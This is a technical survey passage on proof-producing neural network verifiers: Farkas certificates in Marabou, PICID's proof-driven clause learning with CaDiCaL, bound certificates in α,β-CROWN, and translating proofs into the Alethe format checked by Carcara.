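The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist for every contradictory set of linear constraints. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) adapts the lemma to verifiers built on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming. These verifiers store their constraints as equations Ax = 0 and bounds l ≤ x ≤ u, where x is the vector of all the network's variables.

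In this version, the constraints are unsatisfiable exactly when there is a vector w, with one entry per equation, such that wᵀAx is negative for every x within the bounds. To check a given w, a program computes the coefficients c = wᵀA and then the largest possible sum of all c_j x_j, using the upper bound u_j where c_j is positive and the lower bound l_j where c_j is negative. If this sum is below zero, the program accepts w.

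One direction of the lemma is immediate. A solution x would satisfy Ax = 0, which makes wᵀAx zero and therefore not negative.

The other direction has a short geometric proof when all bounds are finite. Let S be the set of values Ax for x within the bounds. S is convex, closed and bounded, and if the constraints have no solution, S does not contain 0. Let p be the point of S closest to 0. Every other point q of S satisfies p·q ≥ p·p, because otherwise a small step from p towards q would stay inside S and come closer to 0. Setting w = −p therefore gives w·q ≤ −p·p < 0 for every q in S, as required.

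The equations cannot include constant terms, but neurons in real networks have biases. To represent a bias, Isac and colleagues add one new variable to each equation and set both its bounds to the constant. The output equation becomes −x3 + x4 − x5 + k = 0, where the lower and upper bounds of k are both −1.

With the constants written out for readability, the two-neuron network has five equations:

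R1: −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − b3 + 1 = 0

R2: x1 + x2 − b4 − 1 = 0

R3: −x3 + x4 − x5 − 1 = 0

R4: x3 − b3 − a3 = 0

R5: x4 − b4 − a4 = 0

The last two define an auxiliary variable a for each neuron, equal to its output minus its input b. This variable is never negative, and it is 0 when the neuron is active. Choosing the active phase sets b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, and choosing the inactive phase sets upper bounds of 0 on b and the output. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) explains that the auxiliary variables reduce a case split to a change of bounds. The 2022 version had to add an equation for every active neuron, so the vectors in its worked example grew from three entries to five as the search went deeper.

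| Clause | w | Combined equation, left side | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | −x3 + x4 − x5 − 1 | −1 |
| ¬v4 ∨ v3 | (−1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | x1 + b3 − 0.5b4 − 1.5 | −0.5 |
| ¬v4 ∨ ¬v3 | (−1, 1, 1, 1, −1) | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − a3 + a4 − x5 − 3 | −0.5 |

Entries of w can be negative because an equation stays true when multiplied by any number. The multipliers for the bounds do not need to be stored because they are the coefficients in the third column. The bounds are not strict, so the table uses x5 ≥ 0 instead of x5 > 0, which makes no difference here because all three values are below zero.

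The vector in the last row also certifies the shorter clause ¬v4. The term −a3 is largest when a3 = 0, and a3 ≥ 0 holds in both phases, so the calculation does not use the assumption that x3 is active. It assumes only a4 ≤ 0, which comes from v4. Resolving ¬v4 with v4 refutes the query in one step. NeuralSAT's run did not derive this clause because it replaced x3 with its lowest value, 0.5, which left the output bound at 0.5. The vector instead uses x3 ≥ b3, which preserves the dependence on the inputs.

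In general, a theory clause needs a literal only for decisions whose bounds appear in the sum. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses this observation to learn clauses. Its verifier looks up where each bound with a nonzero coefficient came from and adds the negation of every decision it finds. If a bound came from an earlier deduction, the verifier repeats the search in that deduction's proof.

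### Building the vector during the search

The simplex algorithm lets a verifier find w without solving a second linear program after each contradiction. It works by adding multiples of equations to one another, so every equation it derives is a combination of the original ones. The multipliers can be read from the derived equation, because each variable that Isac and colleagues added for a constant appears in only one original equation, with coefficient 1. Its coefficient in the derived equation is therefore the multiplier of that original equation.

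In practice, most contradictions come after a long series of tightened bounds. If an equation expresses x_i as a sum of terms c_j x_j, the solver can derive an upper bound for x_i from the upper bounds of the variables with positive c_j and the lower bounds of those with negative c_j. The solver may do this many thousands of times during a search, and most of the resulting bounds are not used in the final contradiction, so storing a separate proof for each would waste memory.

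Isac and colleagues instead keep one vector for the current upper bound of each variable and one for its current lower bound. Call them U_j and L_j. They start as zero vectors, meaning that the bound is given. When the solver tightens the upper bound of x_i, it also computes

U_i = (sum of c_j U_j over positive c_j) + (sum of c_j L_j over negative c_j) + r

where r holds the multipliers that produce the equation it used. The rule for lower bounds swaps U and L on the right. The new vector derives the bound directly from the given bounds, however many intermediate steps there were. For n variables and m equations, the storage is proportional to n × m and does not grow with the number of tightenings. If the lower bound of some x_i ever exceeds its upper bound, then w = U_i − L_i proves the contradiction.

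On the two-neuron network, the procedure reproduces the vector for ¬v4 ∨ v3. Only the first two entries matter, so the other three are left out:

1. With x4 active, b4 ≥ 0. Solving R2 for x2 gives x2 = b4 − x1 + 1, which is at least 0. This uses R2 with the opposite sign, so the vector for the lower bound of x2 is (0, −1).
2. R1 gives b3 = −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, which is at least 0.5. The vector for this bound is half of (0, −1) plus (1, 0) for R1 itself, which makes (1, −0.5).
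3. With x3 inactive, b3 ≤ 0 is a given bound, and its vector is zero. The bounds 0.5 and 0 conflict, and w = (0, 0) − (1, −0.5) = (−1, 0.5).

When the search splits on a neuron, the bounds of the chosen phase become given bounds with zero vectors. The vectors for all other variables stay valid, because a split only tightens bounds. Combining an old vector with the new bounds may prove a tighter bound than the solver recorded, but never a looser one.

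### Bounds that pass through a ReLU

If a neuron's input b is at least 0, the neuron is active and its auxiliary variable a is 0, but no Farkas vector can prove this. With f as the neuron's output, the ReLU allows the points b = 1, f = 1, a = 0 and b = −1, f = 0, a = 1. Every linear constraint that holds at both points also holds at their midpoint, b = 0, f = 0.5, a = 0.5. The midpoint also satisfies b ≥ 0, but a is 0.5 there, so adding multiples of these constraints can never prove a ≤ 0.

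The missing fact, that f and a are never both positive, is not a linear constraint, so a proof brings it in through bound lemmas. Each lemma consists of an earlier bound, a Farkas vector that proves this bound, the name of a rule, and the new bound the rule yields. The checker verifies the vector, checks the step against a fixed list of rules, and then treats the new bound as given.

The 2022 paper listed five such rules. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists the eight rules that the verifier Marabou uses with the auxiliary variable. The last column below shows which rules need the ReLU and which follow from f − b − a = 0, f ≥ 0 and a ≥ 0 alone.

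| Known bound | New bound | Needs the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| f ≤ t | b ≤ t | no |
| b ≥ 0 | a ≤ 0 | yes |
| f ≥ t, with t > 0 | a ≤ 0 | yes |
| a ≥ t, with t > 0 | f ≤ 0 | yes |
| f ≥ t, with t < 0 | f ≥ 0 | no |
| b ≤ t, with t ≥ 0 | f ≤ t | yes |
| a ≤ t | b ≥ −t | no |
| b ≥ t, with t ≤ 0 | a ≤ −t | yes |

The list has no rule for a negative upper bound on b, because two steps cover that case. If b ≤ −0.2, then a = f − b is at least 0.2 by arithmetic, and the fourth rule then gives f ≤ 0.

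In the first step of NeuralSAT's run, R2 gives b4 ≤ 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, with the vector (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The sixth rule carries this bound through the neuron to its output, giving x4 ≤ 2. R3 then gives x5 ≤ 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, the inconclusive bound that the run began with.

A lemma can also supply the reason clause missing from the previous section. After the search fixes v4, the solver derives b3 ≥ 0.5 with the vector (1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0), and the second rule gives a3 ≤ 0, so x3 is active. The only decision bound in the sum is b4 ≥ 0, which comes from v4, so the reason clause for v3 is ¬v4 ∨ v3. Its certificate is already in memory.

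The rules are easy to justify. Desmartin and colleagues report that the theorem prover Imandra proved all eight without human help. The difficulty is the number of lemmas, because a verifier tends to store each one when it finds it, long before it is clear whether the proof will use it.

### The 2022 experiments

Isac and colleagues built the method into Marabou and tested it on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They ran four properties on each of 45 networks, and Marabou returned unsat on 113 of the 180 queries. Each proof is a tree that follows the case splits, with a Farkas vector at each leaf, where the search found a contradiction. The 113 proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of roughly 13,000 per proof.

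Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was on average 66.5% faster than solving. The 5.7% does not include the time lost by switching off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, which the researchers had not yet adapted to record proofs. Marabou's preprocessing ran before the recording started, so the proofs do not cover it.

The checker rejected the vectors of 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. A proof is complete only if all its leaves pass, so these failures left the proofs for 16 of the 113 queries (14%) incomplete. Most of the 16 had a few bad leaves, but one had many. The researchers suspect that this query has numerical problems, such as equations with very small coefficients.

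cvc5, a general-purpose solver for logic and arithmetic that computes more precisely than Marabou, confirmed that all of the 77 leaves were unsatisfiable, taking less than 20 seconds for each. Marabou's verdicts had been right, and only the certificates were wrong. Slow, exact solvers like cvc5 perform very badly on whole networks, but this result suggests that they can repair the few leaves that fail after the fast verifier has done nearly all the work.

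### Bound propagation with optimised slopes

The verifiers that win competitions mostly avoid the simplex algorithm. α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, computes linear bounds on the output by passing coefficients backwards through the network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how the tool checks a box of inputs. It builds a linear function that never exceeds the network's output, finds that function's minimum over the box, and splits the box if the result is inconclusive. A GPU can process tens of thousands of these smaller boxes at once.

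Such a bound is also a list of multipliers, at least for ReLU networks. To see this, take a neuron whose input b lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The tightest convex region around its graph is a triangle. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives the inequalities that describe it:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

CROWN methods replace the neuron with one line below its graph and one above it. The upper line is the third inequality. The lower line is f ≥ αb, where the tool adjusts the slope α between 0 and 1, inclusive, to get the best final bound. This inequality is α times the second inequality plus 1 − α times the first, so the slope is also a multiplier.

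In the two-neuron network, b3 ranges from −0.5 to 2.5 and b4 from −4 to 2, so both neurons are undecided. To bound x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1 from above, the method puts x3 ≥ αb3 and x4 ≤ (b4 + 4)/3 into the equation. This gives

x5 ≤ (1/3 + α/2)x1 + (1/3 − α/2)x2 − α

For α = 0 the largest value of the bound over the input ranges is 1, and for α = 1 it is 1/6, so neither slope proves the property. The best choice is α = 2/3, which eliminates the x2 term and gives x5 ≤ (2/3)(x1 − 1). Since x1 ≤ 1, this proves x5 ≤ 0 without a case split. The certificate consists of the output equation and four multipliers: 1/3 for x3 ≥ 0, 2/3 for x3 ≥ b3, 1 for the upper line of x4, and 2/3 for x1 ≤ 1.

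Case splits also have multipliers. Each split adds a constraint, b ≥ 0 or b ≤ 0, and β-CROWN, another component of the tool, multiplies that constraint by the split's own adjustable parameter β. In the certificate for ¬v4 ∨ v3, these multipliers were 0.5 and 1. If β = 0 for a split, the bound does not use that split's constraint directly.

Any α between 0 and 1 and any nonnegative β give a valid bound, even if the optimisation stopped early. So CROWN bounds can be turned into dual multipliers, which are multipliers that prove a bound. In practice, this conversion has three difficulties.

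The upper line depends on l and u, and for neurons beyond the first layer these are computed bounds that need certificates too. A network with 62,464 neurons can have almost 125,000 such bounds, each with multipliers for the neurons in earlier layers. These bounds may also depend on earlier splits. If the search tightened u after deciding v7, a clause derived from the new upper line needs the literal ¬v7, even if the β for that split is 0.

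The proof could store only the slopes and have the checker repeat the backward pass, which would make the file smaller but checking slower. *TorchLean* (2026) supports a related approach in the proof assistant Lean. An outside verifier supplies bounds, and Lean checks them against the network one node at a time. Its soundness proof for interval bounds, the simplest kind, shows that if every node passes its local check, the bounds hold for the whole network.

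Rounding is a further obstacle, because α,β-CROWN computes in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, as Ladner and colleagues note. In the example above, only the exact slope 2/3 proves the property. With α = 0.666 the output bound is 0.001, and with α = 0.667 it is about 0.0002. No finite decimal or binary floating-point number equals 2/3, so no rounded slope can prove the property. Most proofs leave some margin, however, and for those a checker can take the rounded slopes, recompute the bounds exactly, and accept a slightly weaker result.

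Finally, some steps do not come from the triangle inequalities. α,β-CROWN can add cutting planes, extra linear constraints that exclude parts of the relaxed region, and each needs its own derivation. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the checker would also need a proof that the chosen line stays on one side of the curve. Some tools first replace the network with a smaller, approximate one. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, observe that existing proof-producing verifiers do not support this kind of reasoning. They propose a two-part proof, with one part showing that the smaller network has the property and the other showing that this carries over to the original. An existing proof-producing verifier can supply the first part, and they give a preliminary method for the second.

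Isac and colleagues concede in *PICID* that their verifier does not scale as well as the leading ones because it omits symbolic bounding methods, which they call intrinsically complex to prove. For ReLU networks, the mathematics seems less difficult than they suggest, since every bound of this type has multipliers. The bookkeeping is complex, though, because it has to connect thousands of intermediate bounds across thousands of branches.

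### Exact rational certificates

The effect of rounding also depends on the form of the certificate. The version of the lemma by Isac and colleagues tolerates some rounding. If a solver rounds the vector for ¬v4 ∨ v3 from (−1, 0.5) to (−0.99, 0.5), the x2 terms no longer cancel and 0.005x2 is left over. The checker adds the largest value of that term, 0.01, and the total is still negative, at −0.485. A checker can therefore read a floating-point vector as a list of exact fractions and evaluate it without further rounding, as long as the leftover variables have finite bounds and the margin exceeds the error.

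Gokavarapu uses the textbook form, in which all constraints are inequalities Av ≤ b and the certificate is a list y of nonnegative fractions. The certificate proves a contradiction if yᵀA is exactly zero and yᵀb is negative. It proves a bound cᵀv ≤ τ if yᵀA equals cᵀ exactly and yᵀb is at most τ. Even a small rounding error breaks the equalities, so the verifier has to correct the numbers before it outputs them.

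In return, the certificates can be short. Gokavarapu proves that any contradiction among constraints on d variables has a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero entries, no matter how many constraints there are. But finding such a certificate means solving another linear program, which the method of Isac and colleagues avoids.

The direct certificate for a bound also handles strict inequalities well. In one of the paper's examples, two neurons have outputs z1 and z2, and the property is z1 + z2 ≤ 1/2. Adding four constraints with multipliers 1/4, 1/4, 1 and 1 gives exactly this bound. A proof by contradiction in this form cannot start from z1 + z2 > 1/2, because the form does not allow strict inequalities. The paper's contradiction refutes z1 + z2 ≥ 7/12 instead, so it does not rule out values between 1/2 and 7/12.

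A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), describes a complete verifier built around these certificates. The verifier begins with the triangle inequalities for every undecided neuron. If the relaxed problem has a solution that is not a real counterexample, the verifier imposes the exact ReLU only on the neurons where that solution violates it. When it finds a contradiction, it stores the multipliers and the phases they depend on, which together certify a theory clause excluding that combination of phases.

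The paper also proposes a rule for merging branches. If an output is at most β1 on one half of the input region and at most β2 on the other, then the larger of the two is a bound for the whole region, and the verifier can use it elsewhere in that region. In the paper's example, the bounds 0 and 1 merge to 1, which the triangle inequalities had already given before the split. The example therefore confirms that the rule is valid but doesn't show that it helps.

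Neither paper reports an experiment. The first contains definitions, proofs and examples worked by hand, and the second adds pseudocode and a plan for tests on the competition benchmarks, but no software. The Marabou line of work provides better evidence for exact arithmetic. *PICID* still searches in floating point, but it uses an arbitrary-precision library to convert its Farkas vectors when it writes them in Alethe, a standard proof format. An independent checker that also uses exact arithmetic accepted more than 99% of the proofs. Converting bounds with optimised slopes to exact multipliers is straightforward in theory, but none of these projects has tested it at the scale of α,β-CROWN.

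## Joining the Boolean and arithmetic parts in one proof

A resolution proof assumes its theory clauses without proving them, and a Farkas vector justifies only one theory clause. To certify a whole verdict, a verifier must combine both in a single proof that derives the empty clause from the network's equations. The verifier PICID does this by connecting the SAT solver CaDiCaL to Marabou, which acts as the theory solver. *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) introduced PICID's method for learning clauses. The 2026 version of the paper, *PICID*, adds a translation of the complete proof into a standard format that an independent program can check.

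### How CaDiCaL and Marabou divide the work

The 2026 version illustrates the method on a toy network with three inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons. For each neuron, b is the input, f is the output, and a is the auxiliary variable f − b. The network's output is o.

E1: i1 − i2 − b1 = 0

E2: 2i2 + i3 − b2 = 0

E3: f2 − f1 − o = 0

E4: f1 − b1 − a1 = 0

E5: f2 − b2 − a2 = 0

The query is whether any input gives o ≤ −2. Since f1 is at most 1 and f2 is at least 0, o is at least −1, so no such input exists. The bound lemma f1 ≤ 1 would be enough to prove this without a case split, but the example splits on neuron 1 to show how the parts of a proof fit together.

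CaDiCaL handles the literals v1 and v2 and the clauses over them, and has no access to the neural network. Marabou holds the equations and bounds. The two programs communicate through IPASIR-UP, a general interface for connecting a SAT solver to an outside theory solver. The SAT solver calls all of the interface's functions.

| Function | Purpose in PICID |
|---|---|
| notify_assignment | sends Marabou the neuron phases that CaDiCaL has just fixed |
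| notify_new_decision_level | tells Marabou to save its current state |
| notify_backtrack | tells Marabou to restore the state of an earlier level |
| cb_decide | requests the next decision |
| cb_propagate | requests a literal that follows from the arithmetic |
| cb_add_reason_clause_lit | requests the reason clause for such a literal |
| cb_add_external_clause_lit | collects a conflict clause |
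| cb_check_found_model | requests a check of a total activation pattern |

On the toy network, a run could go like this:

1. CaDiCaL requests literals that follow from the arithmetic. Marabou derives b2 ≥ 0 from E2, so neuron 2 is always active, and it returns v2.
2. CaDiCaL requests a decision, and Marabou proposes v1. CaDiCaL opens level 1 and reports the new assignment. Marabou saves its state, then sets b1 ≥ 0 and a1 ≤ 0.
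3. Marabou finds a contradiction and returns the conflict clause ¬v1.
4. CaDiCaL goes back to level 0, where the new clause forces ¬v1. Marabou restores its old bounds, then sets b1 ≤ 0 and f1 ≤ 0.
5. Marabou finds a second contradiction and returns the clause v1. Resolving v1 with ¬v1 gives the empty clause.

This arrangement closes the gap in the published NeuralSAT algorithm, whose theory solver can fix a phase without recording a clause. Under IPASIR-UP, CaDiCaL can request a reason clause for any literal that Marabou supplied, including v2 in the first step, but it does so only when conflict analysis reaches that literal.

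Marabou chooses the decisions because it has information about the network. It combines its own rules with VSIDS, a SAT-solving rule that prioritizes variables appearing in many recently learned clauses. On a satisfiable query, PICID can stop before CaDiCaL has given every neuron a phase if Marabou finds values that satisfy every equation, bound and ReLU, since those values are a counterexample.

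Users can add their own clauses to the Boolean side. Isac and colleagues use this for neural activation patterns, which require certain neurons to be active and others inactive. VNNLIB, the standard input language for verifiers, gives no access to the neurons inside a network, so specifying such a pattern normally requires changing the network to expose them as outputs. In PICID, the pattern "neurons 1 and 4 active, neuron 7 inactive" is three unit clauses, and its negation is the single clause ¬v1 ∨ ¬v4 ∨ v7. Marabou must then also check any counterexample against the added clauses, because an input can satisfy the network's equations and still violate one of them.

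### Reading a clause off a Farkas vector

When Marabou reaches a contradiction, negating every decision so far would give a clause that excludes only the current branch. PICID instead uses an algorithm called PDCL, for proof-driven clause learning, to find out which decisions the contradiction used. Its input is the Farkas vector w, and it works as follows:

1. Compute the combined equation wᵀAx, whose coefficients are c_j.
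2. For each nonzero c_j, look up the bound that the certificate uses: the upper bound of x_j if c_j is positive, the lower bound if c_j is negative.
3. If the bound comes from the query, add nothing. If it comes from a decision, add the negation of that decision to the clause. If it comes from a bound lemma, put the lemma on a list.
4. Shorten the list with a minimisation routine, then repeat the procedure for each remaining lemma, using the Farkas vector that proved it.

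Marabou treats every phase that CaDiCaL sends as a decision, whether CaDiCaL guessed it or a clause forced it. Lemmas are numbered in the order Marabou derives them, and the analysis of a lemma uses only bounds that existed when the lemma was derived. Without this rule, two lemmas could appear to depend on each other, and the procedure might never end.

In the toy network, the published certificate for the branch with neuron 1 active is w = (1, −1, −1, −1, 1). The running text of the paper prints only four of these numbers, although the proof itself contains all five. Adding the equations with these multipliers gives

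i1 − 3i2 − i3 + o + a1 − a2 = 0

The left side is at most 1 − 0 − 0 − 2 + 0 − 0 = −1, which is the contradiction. Five of the six bounds come from the input ranges, the property, or the definition of a2. The sixth, a1 ≤ 0, comes from the search decision v1, so PDCL returns ¬v1. If the search had fixed 20 more phases before reaching this contradiction, negating every decision would have given a 21-literal clause, but PDCL would still return ¬v1.

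The clause and the certificate are both correct because the sum is negative whenever those six bounds hold. Any other branch with neuron 1 active therefore contains the same contradiction. PDCL also produces reason clauses. For example, to explain why neuron 5 must be inactive, Marabou runs PDCL on the lemma that fixed that neuron's phase and adds ¬v5 to the result.

PDCL is fast because it reuses a vector that Marabou has already computed, but the clause can only be as good as that vector. A worked example in the 2025 version, with a different network, shows how much this matters. The relevant equations are f1 − b3 = 0 and f2 + 2f3 − y = 0, and the query requires y ≤ −1. The paper's certificate multiplies them by −1 and −2, which gives

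−f1 + b3 − 2f2 − 4f3 + 2y = 0

The certificate uses the bound b3 ≤ 0, so the learned clause is v3. Marabou had derived ¬v3 from a lemma that depends on no decision, so its reason clause is just ¬v3. Resolving the two clauses gives the empty clause. But the second equation is contradictory by itself, because f2 and f3 are never negative and y is at most −1, so its left side is at least 1. A certificate that used only this equation would have given the empty clause immediately.

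Even with the paper's vector, the literal v3 is unnecessary. The example gives b3 an upper bound of 1 before any split, and with that bound the left side is still at most −1. PDCL includes a decision whenever its bound appears in the sum, even if a looser bound would have been enough.

The 2025 version compares three ways of learning clauses on a robot navigation benchmark with 2,340 queries, of which 214 are unsatisfiable. The first negates the current assignment, the second reads the clause off the proof, and the third uses the commercial solver Gurobi to find a minimal contradictory subset of the linear constraints. The baseline was Marabou without clause learning or the optimisations that it cannot yet record in proofs. Every configuration solved every query within two hours. On the unsatisfiable queries, all three methods were much faster than the baseline, and reading clauses off the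 proof gave the largest speedup. On the satisfiable queries, they were slightly slower on average, but those queries took little time.

Surprisingly, even the weakest clauses helped. All three learning configurations also used VSIDS and restarts, which probably account for part of the speed-up over the baseline. Comparing the three with each other is fairer, and suggests that a good clause available immediately is more useful than a minimal one that requires further solving. Isac and colleagues report a two- to threefold speed-up over a comparable verifier across several benchmarks. They also report that their tool outperformed NeuralSAT and the fully optimised Marabou on queries with activation patterns, a type of query that suits SAT solvers particularly well.

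PDCL also marks every lemma it visits, and only marked lemmas have to go into the proof. Marabou may derive thousands of bounds that no contradiction uses, and the proof can omit them.

### The Alethe format and its checker

PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a format designed for SMT solvers, which decide formulas that mix logic with theories such as arithmetic. *Alethe* (2021) explains that the format relies mostly on resolution and that its syntax closely follows SMT-LIB, the usual input language of these solvers. The proof assistants Coq and Isabelle can reconstruct Alethe proofs. Solvers unrelated to neural networks also use the format. For example, the *Proof format* page of cvc5's documentation describes Alethe output for linear arithmetic and several other theories.

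An Alethe proof begins with assumptions, which must match the formulas in the problem file. Numbered steps follow, each with a clause, the name of a rule, and the earlier steps that the rule uses. The proof ends with a step whose clause is empty. Carcara, an independent checker written in Rust, tests each step separately, using a procedure for that step's rule.

CaDiCaL's part of the proof translates easily. CaDiCaL can log its learned clauses in LRAT. Each clause becomes the conclusion of an Alethe resolution step, and the clauses named in its hints, in reverse order, become the premises. For ¬v1 ∨ v5 in the five-neuron example, the step is:

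`(step c5 (cl (not v1) v5) :rule resolution :premises (c4 c2 c3 c1))`

A resolution step does not have to state which variable each resolution removes. If a step omits these variables, Carcara tries to infer them from the literals that appear in the premises but not in the conclusion. If that fails, it assumes the conclusion is false and uses unit propagation to look for a conflict among the premises.

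Each such step follows logically from earlier ones, so theory clauses may enter the proof at any point before their first use. This avoids the problem that late theory clauses cause in DRAT.

Marabou's part of the proof takes more work because Alethe has no rule for ReLUs. PICID instead states each ReLU as an assumption with two cases, and derives everything else by ordinary logic. The active case is "b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0", and the inactive case is "b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0". To derive the bound a ≤ 0 from b ≥ 1, for example, the proof goes through these steps:

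1. b ≥ 1 contradicts b ≤ 0.
2. The inactive case includes b ≤ 0, so it is false.
3. One of the two cases must hold, so the active case is true.
4. The active case includes a ≤ 0.

Marabou's own checker does this with a single built-in rule. The Alethe version is longer, but it doesn't require trust in a checker's built-in knowledge of ReLUs, and the steps that separate the two cases appear only once per neuron. If the known bound is b ≥ 0 instead of b ≥ 1, the first step fails, because b = 0 satisfies both cases. The proof then needs arithmetic for the inactive case, where f ≤ 0 and b ≥ 0 imply a = f − b ≤ 0.

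In the published fragment, Isac and colleagues state the assumption by joining the two cases with an exclusive "or", which is false when both cases are true, as they are at b = 0. Taken literally, the assumption excludes every input that puts a neuron at exactly b = 0, although the ReLU allows it. The fragment uses only the fact that at least one case holds. A proof that uses only this fact remains valid with an ordinary "or", and then it covers those inputs too.

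### Turning Farkas vectors into la_generic steps

Alethe's rule for linear arithmetic, la_generic, proves, as a clause, that at least one of several linear constraints must be false. The proof step lists a multiplier for each constraint. The checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier, adds the results, and accepts the clause if the variables cancel and an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1 remains. The checker Carcara does this arithmetic with exact fractions.

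A Farkas vector in Marabou's format contains multipliers for the equations only, so variables are left over in the sum. To cancel them, PICID adds the bounds explicitly. If w gives the combined equation with coefficients c_j, then each bound that the certificate uses gets the multiplier |c_j|. A positive c_j goes with u_j − x_j ≥ 0, and a negative one with x_j − l_j ≥ 0. The terms for a single variable then reduce to a constant:

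c_j x_j + c_j (u_j − x_j) = c_j u_j, if c_j is positive

c_j x_j − c_j (x_j − l_j) = c_j l_j, if c_j is negative

The sum of these constants equals the largest value computed in Marabou's version of the lemma. This sum is negative whenever w is a valid certificate, so the translation always works and needs no further search.

The next table lists the multipliers for the active branch of the toy network. The last column contains a shorter certificate, (1, 0, −1, −1, 0), which leaves out two of the equations and uses f2 ≥ 0 instead of tracing f2 back to the inputs.

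| Constraint | Published certificate | Shorter certificate |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2 | −1 | 0 |
| E3 | −1 | −1 |
| E4 | −1 | −1 |
| E5 | 1 | 0 |
| i1 ≤ 1 | 1 | 1 |
| i2 ≥ 0 | 3 | 1 |
| i3 ≥ 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f2 ≥ 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a2 ≥ 0 | 1 | 0 |
| o ≤ −2 | 1 | 1 |
| a1 ≤ 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both sums come to −1. The published certificate needs a clause with 11 literals, while the shorter one needs a clause with 8. With either certificate, PDCL learns ¬v1, because a1 ≤ 0 is the only bound that depends on a decision. In a real network, an equation can have hundreds of terms, and thousands of steps may refer to it. Alethe proofs can name a formula and then reuse the name, so PICID does not have to write the equation out every time.

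The written definition of `la_generic` wrongly treats the sum of a strict and a non-strict inequality as non-strict, as an issue report in the specification's repository, *Possible mistake in `la_generic` definition*, points out. A checker that follows the text can therefore reject a correct proof, though the flaw cannot make it accept a false one. For the earlier two-neuron network, the bound x5 ≤ 0 and the negated property x5 > 0 add up to the contradiction 0 > 0, but the written definition gives 0 ≥ 0, which is true. Marabou's bounds are all non-strict, so its certificates must reach a strictly negative total anyway.

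### The complete proof for the toy network

In the proof below, v1 stands for the active case of neuron 1 and I1 for its inactive case. The active branch uses the published certificate. The inactive branch needs only equation E3, which requires f2 − f1 − o to be 0. This contradicts the bounds f2 ≥ 0, f1 ≤ 0 and o ≤ −2, which make f2 − f1 − o at least 2.

| Step | Clause | Justification |
|---|---|---|
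| 1 | v1 ∨ I1 | the ReLU assumption for neuron 1 |
| 2 | ¬v1 ∨ (a1 ≤ 0) | the active case includes a1 ≤ 0 |
| 3 | ¬I1 ∨ (f1 ≤ 0) | the inactive case includes f1 ≤ 0 |
| 4 | at least one of the 11 constraints is false | la_generic, with the published multipliers |
| 5 | ¬v1 | resolution of step 4 with the assumptions and step 2 |
| 6 | at least one of E3, f2 ≥ 0, f1 ≤ 0 and o ≤ −2 is false | la_generic |
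| 7 | ¬I1 | resolution of step 6 with the assumptions and step 3 |
| 8 | v1 | resolution of steps 1 and 7 |
| 9 | the empty clause | resolution of steps 5 and 8 |

Ten of the eleven constraints in step 4 are assumptions of the proof, so resolution removes them. Only a1 ≤ 0 remains, and step 2 replaces it with the decision that caused it. This turns the arithmetic into a clause about activation literals. The SAT solver does everything after step 8, which is a single resolution here but on a real network consists of all of CaDiCaL's learned clauses.

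The proof does not include the phase of neuron 2. Marabou derived v2 at the start of the run, but neither contradiction used it, so CaDiCaL never requested the reason clause for v2 and PDCL never marked its lemma.

### Proof holes

Sometimes a verifier cannot justify a step, for instance because its certificate fails in exact arithmetic. Alethe has a rule named "hole" for such steps. A hole can conclude any clause, and later steps can use that clause as usual. Under the specification, a checker must not accept a proof with a hole as valid, but it may give a separate verdict if all the other steps are correct. Carcara therefore reports a proof as "valid", "holey" or "invalid".

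A proof with one hole among 10,000 steps is still useful because it leaves only one claim to check. If that claim is a theory clause, an exact solver can check it separately, as cvc5 did for Marabou's failed certificates in 2022. Since cvc5 can now write Alethe proofs for linear arithmetic, its proof of the clause could in principle fill the hole.

### Results on ACAS Xu and a false unsat verdict

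Isac and colleagues evaluate the 2026 version on four benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, they also compare PICID with NeuralSAT. Carcara, an independent checker, accepted more than 99% of PICID's proofs.

| Result on ACAS Xu | PICID, no parallel workers | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|
| unsat verdicts | 95 | 135 |
| verdicts with a fully checked proof | 94 | 58 |
| share of verdicts with a fully checked proof | 99% | 43% |

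The remaining PICID proof contained holes. NeuralSAT solved 40 more queries, but 77 of its unsat verdicts were not certified, which doesn't suggest that they are wrong. NeuralSAT is clearly the stronger tool here for users who only want an answer, partly because PICID cannot use symbolic bound tightening, but PICID delivers 62% more checked answers.

ACAS Xu suits PICID well, though, because its networks are small and Marabou was developed with them as a main test case. The comparison provides little evidence about image classifiers with tens of thousands of neurons.

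PICID returned "unsat" on one query from CERSYVE, a benchmark of control problems, although the query has a solution. The proof contained holes, so it could not pass as valid, and a user who insists on complete proofs would have rejected the verdict without knowing of any counterexample.

The holes also help locate the error when a verifier reports a satisfiable query as unsatisfiable. If the assumptions describe the query correctly and every other step passes the check, at least one hole must state something false, because a satisfiable query has no refutation. A developer can then examine the few claims in the holes instead of searching the whole verifier.

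A proof can have holes because the verdict is false or because the certificate for a true verdict is poor. The property in the ACAS Xu example may well hold even though its proof has holes. In both cases, an exact solver should check the missing steps. If it proves them all, the verdict is confirmed. If it finds a solution to the constraints of a step, that step was wrong, and the solution may lead to an actual counterexample.

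## Branching trees as proofs, and how long proofs must be

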